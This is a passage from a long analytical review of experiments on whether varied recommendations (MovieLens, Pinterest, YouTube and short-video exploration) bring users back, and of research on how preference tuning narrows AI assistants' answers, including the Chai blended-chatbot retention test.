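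The discussion section of the paper attributes the extra logins to generalists, but the paper's own results show a significant increase only for specialists.

The rise in specialists' logins, 46% with the slider during the test, is the closest thing to a retention gain in any of these tests, but there are several reasons to doubt that variety caused it. Most people in the slider group would have seen the middle setting, which was less varied than the carousel, yet specialists in that group logged in more than specialists with the carousel. The films that specialists went on to rate were no more varied in either group than in the control group. Any new feature at the top of the page might also have attracted people.

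Chance is also a serious possibility, because each of the six groups had only about 300 people. The increase of 2.6 logins has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 4.3. The researchers checked that the groups had behaved similarly a month before the test, but with so few people, that check could easily have missed a 20% difference in logins.

They also compared three versions pairwise on seven measures, for two kinds of user and two periods, which gives 84 comparisons. At the paper's loosest significance threshold, 10%, about eight of these would appear to show an effect even if the features did nothing, and the paper describes fourteen. The login results are among the strongest, so they are less likely than most to be false alarms, but a larger test would have to confirm them.

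### Skin tones in Pinterest's fashion results

Pinterest has run larger tests of a different kind of variety. Its software sorts images of people into four ranges of skin tone, and its fashion results used to come mostly from the lighter ranges. Silva, Juneja and colleagues (2023) describe in *Representation Online Matters* how the company changed this in search results, product recommendations and the first feed that new users see. They measured diversity as the share of requests with all four ranges among the top results.

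The first method was a round-robin, which picks from each of the four ranges in turn. A determinantal point process later replaced it because the round-robin offered no good way to weigh variety against relevance.

| Where | Change | Length | Diversity | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Round-robin added | 5 weeks | +250% | Rose, size not given |
| Search | Point process replaced round-robin | 3 weeks | Little change | Rose, size not given |
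| Related products | Round-robin added | 10 weeks | +270% | No clear change |
| Related products | Point process replaced round-robin | 4 weeks | Slightly lower | Clicks and saves up more than 5% |
| New users' feed | Round-robin by topic and skin tone | 6 weeks | +109% | No clear change |
| New users' feed | Round-robin by skin tone only | 4 weeks | +650% | No clear change |

Pinterest used a round-robin to make these results several times more diverse without measurably losing engagement. For related products, though, a slightly less diverse ranking that paid more attention to relevance then increased engagement by more than 5%. A neutral result therefore shows only that a change did about as well as whatever it replaced, and there may be a better way to add similar variety.

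Silva and colleagues also report that daily and weekly active users rose in the search tests. They give no figures and do not make clear whether the comparison was with the round-robin or with undiversified Pinterest results. If it was with the round-robin, the gain came from better ranking at about the same level of diversity.

*Designing Inclusive Platforms* describes a later test in more detail, covering 638,683 people in six English-speaking countries for four weeks in spring 2023. When someone clicked on a fashion Pin, the control group saw Pinterest's usual set of similar Pins, and the treatment group saw a set balanced by skin tone using a point process. In the treatment group, the top 20 results included all four skin-tone ranges three times as often, and images of people with deeper skin tones were shown about 33% more often.

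People saved about 15% more images with deeper skin tones. Total Pins saved rose by 0.46%, an increase indistinguishable from zero, and the number of days on which people logged in and used the feature did not clearly change.

The researchers argue that people welcomed the new images and were not just reacting to seeing more of them. The evidence on this is mixed. Saves of these images rose by less than showings did, so saves per showing fell. The paper reports a rise when it calculates the save rate request by request, perhaps because that method gives less weight to the heaviest users. People also did not hide more Pins, though they could have done so with one click if they disliked the results.

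A second test, on about 838,000 people, balanced the results by body type as well. Total saves rose by 0.10%, again indistinguishable from zero.

The researchers also looked at about 800,000 people nine months after Pinterest launched the skin-tone change for everyone. Total saves had held steady, and people were still saving a more varied mix than before the launch, though the increase in variety had shrunk. The researchers acknowledge that they no longer had a control group, so other developments over those nine months could have hidden a gain or loss from the change.

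These tests varied one attribute of the images and kept the rest of the recommendation much the same. Someone who clicked on a summer dress still saw summer dresses, on a wider range of models. This probably helps explain why engagement held steady, and it means the tests provide little evidence about feeds that mix dresses with gardens and bookshelves.

### Which users gain

The average result of the four-week Pinterest test combined groups that responded differently. One group had been in the top fifth over the previous three months both for the variety of skin tones they saw and for how often they saved images with deeper skin tones. These users saved about 11% more Pins in total. Everyone else saved slightly fewer, though the drop was not statistically significant.

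*Designing Inclusive Platforms* describes the first group as people who had sought diverse content, though "people who liked images with deeper skin tones and had trouble finding them" would be more exact. The new policy raised the number of such images from about four in every 20 results to six. For most other users, images with lighter skin tones fell from about 16 in every 20 to 14. The first group gained because the results matched a preference that Pinterest's usual system had served badly, so the change was closer to better personalisation than to variety for its own sake.

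A flat average can also hide a small loss for some users. If the group that gained 11% made a tenth of all saves, it would have added 1.1% to the total. The total rose by only 0.46%, so everyone else's saves would have fallen by about 0.7%. A platform might accept that loss in exchange for the gain.

On MovieLens, the extra logins came from specialists, the people whose past choices showed the least interest in variety. In Spotify's one-week test of three rankers, by contrast, specialists gained the most from songs close to what they already played. One possible explanation is that a recommender trained on narrow ratings gives specialists especially repetitive film suggestions, so a broad row adds more for them. Generalists may already have had varied suggestions, so the extra row gave them mostly weaker matches.

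What people say about variety may also be a poor guide to how they respond to it. Among the 152 people with a new feature who answered the MovieLens survey, generalists were more satisfied with the changes than specialists. Yet the generalists were the ones who saved fewer films, and after the test those who had used the carousel also gave slightly lower ratings, averaging 2.71 against 2.94 in the control group.

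### What the flat results can rule out

These two tests could have missed small effects. In the skin-tone test, the 95% confidence interval for total saves runs from about −3.4% to +4.3%. The data rule out a loss of 5% but not a loss of 2%, which would matter to a company of Pinterest's size. The body-type test has a narrower interval, from about −1.4% to +1.6%. Pinterest would need nearly 80 million users to reliably detect a 0.5% change with data as noisy as those in the skin-tone test. The researchers analysed only a random sample of the people in the experiment, so the company could probably have measured the effect more precisely with the full data.

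An experiment's length matters as well as its size. A ten-week test would show about 80% of the eventual effect on daily use, at the pace the workshop participants gave for social media. The ten-week test of related products, with a few million people per group, therefore comes closest to showing that variety made no difference. But Silva and colleagues do not give a confidence interval for it. They report no clear change in engagement and do not mention retention.

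| Test | What it can support | Why it cannot settle retention |
|---|---|---|
| pass Culture | Variety reduced clicks substantially | Ten days, return visits not reported |
| Spotify podcasts | Personalisation increased streams and narrowed listening | Variety not randomised, cancellations not reported |
| MovieLens | Specialists may have logged in more | About 300 people per group, new feature as well as new films |
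| Pinterest, four-week skin-tone test | No loss of saves above about 3% | Too few people to detect a small change |
| Pinterest, ten-week test | Engagement held steady with far more diverse results | No interval, retention not reported |

These tests show that variety can fail to increase engagement, or reduce it, in the short run. None of them contradicts YouTube's finding that a more diversified page slightly increased daily use. The pass Culture test stopped after ten days, too soon to tell whether the loss would have reversed or whether variety would have driven people away for good.

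### Why flat results are seldom published

A result showing no difference is hard to publish because readers cannot easily tell whether there was no effect or the test was too weak to detect one. To show that the test was large enough, the team often has to disclose the number of users and the variance of the data, which companies tend to keep confidential. Readers are less likely to question a statistically significant gain of 0.05%, even if the test was no better.

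Companies tend to write papers about the changes they launch, so a team that adds variety only to improve retention and finds no effect will usually drop the idea without reporting it.

The published tests came from organizations that had other reasons to run or publish them. pass Culture has a public mission to broaden young people's cultural lives, and it publishes its app's code. Pinterest wanted more people to feel represented in its results, so a test that increased diversity without hurting engagement counted as a success. MovieLens doesn't depend on advertising or subscriptions, and its researchers could publish a drop in wishlist additions without embarrassing an employer.

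The published experiments that found no change in engagement mostly concern skin tone, body type and cultural categories, because organisations want those kinds of variety even when engagement doesn't improve. Companies have the least reason to publish failed attempts to make a feed less repetitive, which would be the most direct evidence against a retention benefit.

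## Why a varied feed might bring people back

A varied feed may be more likely to contain something a person wants that day, and it may keep them from getting tired of the things they like. It may also teach the recommender more about people's tastes, or help good new items find an audience. These explanations differ in how soon a gain should appear and which kind of test would detect it. Most published tests measure only the total effect, so YouTube's gain of 0.05% in daily users doesn't show which explanation is right.

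### Covering uncertain wants

A recommender usually has to guess what a person wants on a given visit. Suppose someone opening a film service wants a comedy with probability 0.7 and a thriller with probability 0.3. She has a 50% chance of liking any film of the kind she wants, and she never likes a film of the other kind. The table shows the slate most likely to include at least one film she likes.

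| Slots | Best slate | Chance that something pleases her | Chance with comedies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 comedy | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 2 comedies | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 2 comedies, 1 thriller | 67.5% | 61.25% |
| 5 | 3 comedies, 2 thrillers | 83.75% | 67.8% |
| 10 | 6 comedies, 4 thrillers | 97.0% | 69.9% |

Suppose a viewer has a 70% chance of wanting a comedy, a 30% chance of wanting a thriller, and a 50% chance of liking any film of the kind she wants. If the first slot goes to a comedy, a second comedy helps only if she wants a comedy, dislikes the first one and likes the second, which adds 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 17.5 percentage points to the chance that she finds a film she likes. A thriller would add 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 points, so with two slots, two comedies succeed 52.5% of the time and one film of each kind 50%. A third comedy would add only 8.75 points, so the third slot should go to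 a thriller. In this example, variety helps only if there are at least three slots.

*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of calculation to explain why accuracy and variety seem to conflict. Standard accuracy measures count how many of the recommended items a person would like. In the example, she would like an average of 1.05 films out of three comedies, and 0.85 out of two comedies and a thriller. By that count, an all-comedy slate is best, however long the slate is. But she will watch only one film this evening, so whether the slate has a film she would like matters more than how many it has.

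The conflict grows as people use more of the items they see. If she planned to watch two films, the best slate in the example would have comedies in the first four slots and its first film from another genre in the fifth.

The right amount of variety also depends on how much the items differ in value. Peng and colleagues worked out the best mix for very long slates. For someone who wants comedies 70% of the time, their formulas give these shares:

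| Value of films of the right kind | Share of comedies in the best slate |
|---|---|
| Each film either pleases her or does not | 50% |
| Values spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum | 60% |
| Better films are steadily rarer (exponential distribution) | 70% |
| A few films are worth far more than the rest (Pareto distribution with exponent 2) | 84% |

If a few comedies are worth far more than the others, it makes sense to keep looking for one, so the slate stays narrower. The 70% row meets a standard called calibration, which the Netflix researcher Harald Steck proposed. Under this standard, the mix of recommendations should match the mix of what the person watches.

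The best mix also depends on how picky people are. Peng and colleagues give the example of grocery shops, which devote more space to ice cream than to milk although more customers want milk. Almost any milk will do, but people have particular tastes in ice cream. If 90% of milks satisfy someone who wants milk and 30% of ice creams satisfy someone who wants ice cream, the formula for a very large shop gives ice cream about 87% of the space.

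These results come from mathematics and computation, not from tests on users. Although the people in the model don't prefer variety, the best slate for them is often varied. The model implies that variety should help from the first visit, and should help more on long slates and for people whose wants are hard to guess. The usual click rate could fall at the same time. In the three-slot example, the mixed slate contains 19% fewer films that the user would like, but the chance that she finds at least one is 10% higher.

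This argument probably doesn't explain away the loss of clicks at pass Culture. Each item on its home page had about a 0.5% chance of a click, so a full page of 60 produced only about a third of a click on average. Unless a minority clicked a lot, few people clicked twice, so the drop in clicks was probably also a drop in the number of people who found something. When each item is so unlikely to succeed, similar items are barely redundant. If films of the right kind each had a 0.5% chance of pleasing the person in the example, the first 170 slots of the best slate would all be comedies.

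YouTube's intent algorithm rests on similar reasoning, but its test did not isolate the effect of covering several wants.

### Satiation

People also tire of things they like. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, describe this with two formulas. In a simplified form without random noise, the satiation *s* with one kind of item at step *t* is

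*s*ₜ = γ(*s*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ₋₁)

where *u* is 1 if the person saw that kind of item at the previous step and 0 if not. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that lasts from one step to the next. The item's appeal is then

appeal = *b* − λ*s*ₜ

where *b* is its appeal to someone who has not seen any recently and λ is how strongly satiation reduces it.

Suppose comedies have a fresh appeal of 10 and thrillers 7, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 4 for both. After one comedy, satiation with comedies is 0.5 × (0 + 1) = 0.5, so the next comedy has an appeal of 10 − 4 × 0.5 = 8. If the person watches a thriller instead, satiation with comedies drops to 0.25, and the comedy after that has an appeal of 9. The table shows three feeds of six videos each (C = comedy, T = thriller).

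| Feed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C C C C C C | 10 | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 6.13 | 43.9 |
| C T C T C T | 10 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 8.75 | 5.75 | 46.5 |
| C T C C T C | 10 | 7 | 9 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 8.38 | 48.4 |

The repetitive feed leads 18 to 17 after two videos but trails 25 to 26 after three. The feed with two comedies for every thriller outperforms strict alternation because comedies are still better than thrillers, which is one reason the best amount of variety can be well below the maximum.

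Liu and colleagues prove that if all kinds of item have the same appeal, satiation rate and recovery rate, the best plan is to rotate through them in a fixed order. A recommender that always picks the item with the highest current appeal will do exactly this. In the example with unequal genres, that recommender scores 47.4, not far below the best feed in the table. A recommender that doesn't plan ahead can therefore produce a reasonably varied feed if it tracks how satiated the person is. Liu and colleagues point out that most recommendation algorithms instead treat preferences as fixed, and such an algorithm would show comedies every time.

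How long this takes depends on how quickly people recover. If satiation halves with each video, it will be gone by the next day, so a repetitive feed mainly makes individual visits worse. If 90% of it lasts from one day to the next, satiation takes about a week to halve, and someone who sees the same genre every day will still be getting more tired of it after three weeks. A two-week test would then measure about three quarters of the effect.

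Psychologists have found that people become satiated with many goods. Liu and colleagues also cite marketing studies in which price, design and promotion did not fully explain why shoppers switched brands, though some shoppers may have switched out of curiosity. To isolate satiation in a feed, a platform could show two groups the same items in different orders. The sliding-window tests by Li and colleagues came fairly close to this, but the changes in time per user were too small to settle the question.

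### Learning from a narrow feed

A narrow feed also gives the recommender narrower data, as Pinterest's engineers noted, and that can make its next recommendations narrower still. In a 2020 post about Instagram, engineers at Meta illustrated this loop with marbles in an urn.

In a simple model of a feed, an urn starts with one red marble for action films and one grey marble for comedies, because the person likes both equally. At each step, a marble is drawn at random, the person watches a film of that kind, and the marble goes back in with another of the same colour. If the first film is an action film, the chance of another rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After three action films in a row, it is 4/5. In a second version, the extra marble has the opposite colour, so each action film makes a comedy more likely, and the urn settles at an even mix. Meta's engineers expected the second kind of feed to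 preserve broad interests but engage people poorly at first, and they recommended a feed between the two.

They also wrote that one colour eventually dominates heavily in the first version, which is an overstatement. After many draws, every long-run share of red between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so one colour ends up with more than 90% of the marbles only one time in five. The urn does show that chance events at the start can permanently shape a feed. A recommender that always showed the kind of film with more marbles would produce the outcome the engineers feared, because one action film at the start would rule out comedies for good.

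In the urn model, what a person likes and what the service has recorded are also the same thing. But someone can keep liking comedies while her viewing history fills up with action films. The harm then comes from the service's poor information about her tastes, which haven't changed.

An ordinary A/B test can detect part of this effect. People who see a more varied feed build up more varied histories, and the recommender uses each person's history. But companies usually train the same models on data from all users, so anything the models learn from the varied group also improves recommendations for the control group.

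In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues at Google (2024) designed a test to get around this and ran it on a short-video platform with billions of users. They studied exploration, which means deliberately showing items whose appeal the system can't yet predict well. The exploring system drew each video's score at random from a range of plausible values, so uncertain videos sometimes ranked high. The team kept the logs from the exploring and ordinary systems separate and trained a model on each. They then used both models in the same non-exploring recommender and compared how satisfied users were.

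The model trained on the exploration data produced more satisfied users, and the gap was still widening after three months. Since neither group saw deliberately unusual recommendations at that stage, the gain must have come from better data. This is the clearest evidence for any of the four explanations, but it concerns exploration rather than variety, since a video can be hard to predict and still closely resemble the others on the page.

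### A wider catalogue

Showing unfamiliar items also helps the platform discover which of them are good. A system that relies on past reactions rarely recommends new videos with no views, so it concentrates on a small part of the catalogue. Su and colleagues reserved some slots in the feed for new or little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive interactions, it was no longer eligible for those slots and had to compete like any other. They counted how many videos went on to find an audience.

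| Further positive interactions | Period | Change in number of videos reaching this level |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The reserved slots produced more big hits as well as more minor successes. The gap between the two groups' seven-day counts also widened over time, because creators with videos in the exploration group went on to make more videos that found an audience.

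A test that splits only users would miss this. If the exploration group turns an unknown video into a hit, the control group's recommender can show it too, so both groups benefit. The exploration group would also be too small to make much difference. Suppose a video needs 100 positive interactions to get established and would receive 200 if everyone explored. If only 5% of users explore the whole catalogue, it will receive about 10. Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well, so that 5% of users explored 5% of the catalogue and a matching control group saw only a separate set of videos. They often put all of a creator's videos in the same group.

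To find out whether a larger catalogue brings people back, researchers hid a random share of the catalogue from each user in a separate four-week test. They counted the people who visited each day and had a satisfying experience, as predicted by a model trained on surveys. That number fell, and the loss grew over the four weeks and was roughly proportional to the amount of catalogue that was effectively missing.

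This shows that shrinking the catalogue hurts, but it doesn't establish that enlarging it helps. People may notice losing videos they would have loved more than they notice gaining a few extra ones. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may level off once the catalogue is large enough. They also measured the catalogue's growth and the effect of shrinking it in separate experiments, so the study doesn't give the net effect of exploration on all the platform's users.

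The benefit also doesn't require any one person's recommendations to be varied. A platform could introduce unknown bakers by showing ten of their recipes to each cake lover. That would spread consumption across more creators and increase aggregate diversity if the platform measured it by creator, but each person would still see only cake recipes.

### How much exploration people will accept

Learning and a wider catalogue both depend on users tolerating some items that may not suit them. In *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018) asked over 600 people to choose a film to watch from an invented streaming service, and varied how much exploration the recommendations included.

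Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, an article about the study, explains that a panel recommended five films based on a shortlist each person was building. In six versions of the service, zero to five of these films were random. One or two random films had no significant effect on how relevant, helpful or transparent people found the recommendations, and little effect on how much they interacted with them. With more than two, these ratings fell and interaction dropped sharply. Kim (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems*, puts the threshold at more than 60% of the list.

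Tolerance for random films might run out suddenly because each one added reduces coverage by more than the last. Suppose each relevant film has a 50% chance of appealing to someone and random films never do. With five relevant films, there is a 97% chance that at least one appeals. Replacing them one at a time with random films lowers this to 94%, 88%, 75%, 50% and finally 0%. The first replacements have little effect because several relevant films remain, any of which might appeal.

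The study is a limited guide to retention. If each person used only one version, there were about 100 people per version, so the researchers could easily have missed a small loss from one or two random films. Participants also used the service only once, for an assigned task, and had no subscription to cancel. But Microsoft's researchers chose the films at random to find the worst harm that exploration could do, and a real system would choose more carefully.

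Telling people about exploration may make them more willing to accept it. In Kim's experiment, 94 online workers chose films with two interfaces. One mixed unlabelled exploratory films into the recommendations, and the other put them in a separate, labelled list. People gave more feedback on the exploratory films when they were labelled, and rated that interface higher for novelty, diversity, trust and satisfaction. The label may not fully explain these results, because the separate list also meant that the main list contained only real recommendations.

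Tolerance may also vary from person to person. In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) report that adding more exploration stops helping sooner for people with short histories than for others. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the coverage argument, since newcomers' wants are the hardest to guess. But the evidence comes from old logs of film ratings and music listening, and nobody saw the recommendations. One of the study's main measures was whether a list contained the item that the person chose next, so a list that would have introduced someone to a new favourite counts as a failure.

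### When each effect should appear

The four explanations predict different patterns over time.

| Explanation | First days | Later | Would an ordinary A/B test detect the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering uncertain wants | More visits end with something good, though clicks per item may fall | Gain continues | Yes |
| Satiation | Little change or a small loss | Gain grows over minutes or weeks, depending on how fast people recover | Yes, if it runs long enough |
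| Learning | Possible loss from showing uncertain items | Gain grows over months | Only the part that comes from each person's own history |
| Wider catalogue | Possible loss from showing uncertain items | Gain grows over months as creators respond | Hardly at all |

YouTube's tests found a gain that grew over time, with no early loss reported. This best fits the idea that a varied feed helps by covering more of what a user might want when the system is unsure. It could also fit satiation, if people tire of repetition within a single visit. Pinterest's engineers describe a repetitive feed that does better at first and then worse, which fits either satiation or the system learning less about its users. They mention both shorter visits and poorer data.

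Growth alone is weak evidence for any of these explanations, because daily use responds slowly even when users get the full benefit on the first day.

A six-week test by Su and colleagues narrows the possible explanations a little. An exploring recommender served 0.3% of traffic, and the number of satisfied daily users rose steadily compared with the control group. People also responded positively to videos on 1.25% more topics. With so little traffic, the exploring group could hardly have changed the shared catalogue or training data, and the control group would have benefited from any such changes too. The gain must have come from what people saw and from their own histories. The researchers suggest that people discovered new interests or preferred newer videos on that part of the platform.

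Switching a varied feed off after several months would reveal more about why it helps than watching its benefit grow. If variety had helped only by covering more of what people want, visits would become less successful straight away. If it had kept people from tiring of repetition, the benefit would fade as they tired of it again. If it had helped the recommender learn about each person, the benefit would last longer, until their histories filled up with narrower choices. The MovieLens experiment included a step like this, and specialists kept logging in more often after the new features were removed. That could reflect what the recommender had learned, but habit or chance is at least as likely.

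## What has been measured in AI assistants

Researchers have repeatedly found that AI assistants give similar answers when given the same open-ended request many times. Almost no one has tested whether this makes users leave. The closest evidence is a 2024 experiment in which the company Chai Research mixed replies from three chatbots and kept more users, but the mixture may have differed from each single chatbot in quality as well as variety.

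### How preference tuning narrows answers

Preference tuning takes three steps. People compare answers, a model learns which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the assistant towards answers that this model scores highly. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators read a conversation and ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. A reward model then learned to give each reply a score, *r*, that predicts these choices:

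P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

In the last step, the assistant writes several replies to the same message, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Meta's method also penalizes the model for differing too much from its earlier versions.

The reward model scores each reply separately, so varying the answers does not raise the assistant's reward. Suppose an untuned assistant, asked for a metaphor about time, compares it to a river in half its replies and to a weaver in the other half. If 60% of raters prefer the river, the river's score will be ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 higher. Tuning also penalizes departures from the original mix of answers. If this penalty has weight β, the best mix gives each answer a share proportional to its original share times e^(*r*/β), where *r* is its score.

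| Weight of the penalty (β) | Answers that use the river |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% |

If the penalty is weak, the assistant almost always gives the answer that a modest majority of raters prefer, even though 40% of people would have preferred the weaver.

This matters most where tastes differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people judge each pair of answers to open-ended requests, and the judges frequently disagreed about which was better. Reward models predicted people's ratings less well for answers that divided them. At Meta, a trained reward model matched annotators' choices 71% of the time when three annotators had agreed unanimously. The match rate was only 60% when the researchers picked one annotator's choice at random, barely better than an untrained model's 59%. The disagreement probably reflects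 both carelessness and taste, and using a single score treats both as noise.

### Three kinds of output diversity

Variety in an assistant's answers can mean how much the suggestions within one reply differ, which is like the diversity of a recommender's slate. It can also mean how much the answers differ when the same model gets the same request again, or how much they differ between users.

An assistant can score well on one measure of variety and badly on others. If it answered every request for a metaphor with the same list of ten unrelated metaphors, it would have high variety within each reply and none across requests or users.

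### Repeated requests

Most measurements compare a model's answers to the same request, because this requires only a model and a prompt. Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests based on ones that people had typed to a chatbot, and collected 50 answers per request from each of 25 models, using settings that make the choice of words fairly random. They converted the answers to embeddings and averaged the similarity over all pairs of answers from the same model to the same request. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

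Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Someone who switches assistants to get a fresh idea may therefore not get one.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that a similarity of 0.8 is less striking than it seems. Two descriptions of a slim phone case with bold designs will both mention phones, slimness and bold designs, however different their selling points are. It is fairer to compare 0.8 with the similarity between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. For up to 50 of the original prompts, they found that the median similarity between such answers was 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of pairs above 0.8.

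Some convergence remains after this correction. The original study's pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. The correction may also be too strong, because language models wrote the comparison answers too. Any style that models share raises the similarity of those pairs, and that shared style is part of what people complain about. Neither group of researchers collected answers from people, who would probably repeat each other to some extent too. For example, if fifty people wrote a metaphor about time, quite a few would probably mention a river.

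The river is also the best-known example from the original study, in which Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. The answers formed two visible clusters, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and weaving in 13.6%, and many rarer comparisons made up the rest. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, the river appeared in 90.2%. The answers do concentrate on the river, but time was a favourable topic for showing this. Of twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues chose in advance, time produced the least varied answers within each model.

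They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety. They quote Jiang and colleagues as concluding that developers need to solve the problem in training. Another version of the *Artificial Hivemind* paper describes training as only one part of a broader solution, because people shouldn't have to adjust settings to get varied answers. Few users will adjust them, so the variety of default answers matters even if better prompts can increase it.

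### Which stage of training removes variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reviews earlier studies that disagreed about which stage of post-training reduces the variety of a model's output. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less varied. Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found the steepest drop in variety in storytelling at direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on compared pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Dang and colleagues (2025) attributed the loss in reasoning tasks to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

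Karouzos and colleagues could compare the stages directly because the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, published a copy of the model after each stage. The researchers gave each copy prompts from 15 tasks, collected 16 answers to every prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the original model's variety each stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

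| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, reinforcement learning only | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Preference tuning accounted for about a third of the loss of variety in the Instruct version and very little in the Think version. The training examples seem to explain much of the difference. The Think version learned to imitate answers from only two other models and lost more than half of its variety. The Instruct version started from that narrowed model, and further training on examples from more sources raised its variety from 38% to 62% of the original level. Preference tuning then removed more from the Instruct version because it had more variety left.

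These figures may understate the influence of preference tuning, because the models that supplied the examples had already been through post-training, and an assistant fine-tuned to imitate them can inherit their narrowness. Karouzos and colleagues also studied only one family of fairly small models, and most of the tasks came from standard benchmarks rather than conversations with users.

Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers, which usually differ from one another more than right ones do. On a set of school maths problems, the original model got 56% of single attempts right and the Think version 93%. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained, so most of the loss was among correct answers. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% of the drop remained.

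After tuning, the effective number of different stories among 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A language model judge still preferred the tuned models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. The tuned stories were more similar to each other but used more varied wording, so a measure based on vocabulary would have shown variety increasing.

Switching off the Think version's reasoning did not bring variety back, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training cannot fix the problem on their own. Schaeffer and colleagues' success with prompts does not necessarily contradict this, because they show that models can produce unusual answers when the prompt encourages them, while Karouzos and colleagues show how rarely those answers appear otherwise.

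### Within a reply and across users

Researchers have paid much less attention to variety within a reply. Schaeffer and colleagues measured it incidentally in their study of metaphors. The prompt asked for one metaphor, but 132 of the 750 answers offered a choice of several, usually four or five. Five of the 15 models wrote most of these answers.

Most of the variety came from the menus. Of the 37 things that the models compared time to, 26 appeared only in menus. Schaeffer and colleagues summarise the spread with the exponential of Shannon entropy, which gives the number of equally common comparisons that would be just as varied. It was 6.23 for all the answers and 1.86 for the 617 answers that used one metaphor. This method pools everything the models mention, so a model that always offered the same menu would still count as varied. However, a person reading one answer would see more variety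 in a menu than in another answer that compares time only to a river.

No published study appears to measure directly how much an assistant's answers differ between users. Repeating a request gives a rough estimate, because two users who ask the same question of an assistant with no memory of them are in effect sampling the same model twice. Jiang and colleagues found phrases repeated word for word even when they paraphrased a request, so differences in users' wording may not make the answers much more varied. Karouzos and colleagues cite Padmakumar and He (2024), who found that writing with a language model made the content of people's texts less diverse. That study measured what people wrote with the model's help, not the model's answers.

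Memory and personal profiles could make assistants' answers differ more from one another. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of personalised conversation, compares replies tailored to a user's profile with untailored ones. Users who give feedback freely preferred the tailored reply 62.8% of the time and critical users 61.3%, but lenient users preferred it only 43.9% of the time and silent users 39.5%. GPT-5.5 was the only assistant whose tailored replies did better with all five kinds of user. The benchmark does not report how much the tailored replies differed from one another, and an assistant could mention each user's job and home town while giving everyone the same advice.

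OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an April 2025 statement about an update it had withdrawn, that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference."

### Chai's mixture of three chatbots

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, report a test on new users of Chai Research's platform, where people chat with AI characters for entertainment. Each randomly assigned group talked to one system for a month. Three groups each had a single small model (Pygmalion, Vicuna or Chai's own), and a fourth had OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. For the "Blended" group, the system picked one of the three small models at random to write each reply. Every model received the whole conversation so far, including the other models' replies.

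Retention was the share of new users who came back a given number of days after joining, and engagement was based on the time people spent. On day 20, Blended beat GPT-3.5 and all three of its component models on both measures. The table shows the starting values and trends of curves fitted to the daily results. A higher starting value means a better start relative to Pygmalion, and a higher trend means the advantage grew faster.

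| System | Engagement, start | Engagement, trend | Retention, trend | Computation per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pygmalion (comparison) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Chai's model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Vicuna | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Blended | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 29.2 |

Vicuna had the best retention trend but started much lower, and Lu and colleagues estimated that it would need about a year to catch up with Blended.

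These values are hard to convert into ordinary percentages. In the paper's formula, the logarithm of the retention ratio is the starting value plus the trend times the logarithm of the day. With Blended's starting value of 0.2 and trend of 0.5, its retention on day 20 would be e^(0.2 + 0.5 × 3.0), or about 5.5 times Pygmalion's. That is hard to believe when Pygmalion wrote a third of Blended's replies, so the researchers may have rescaled the numbers without saying so.

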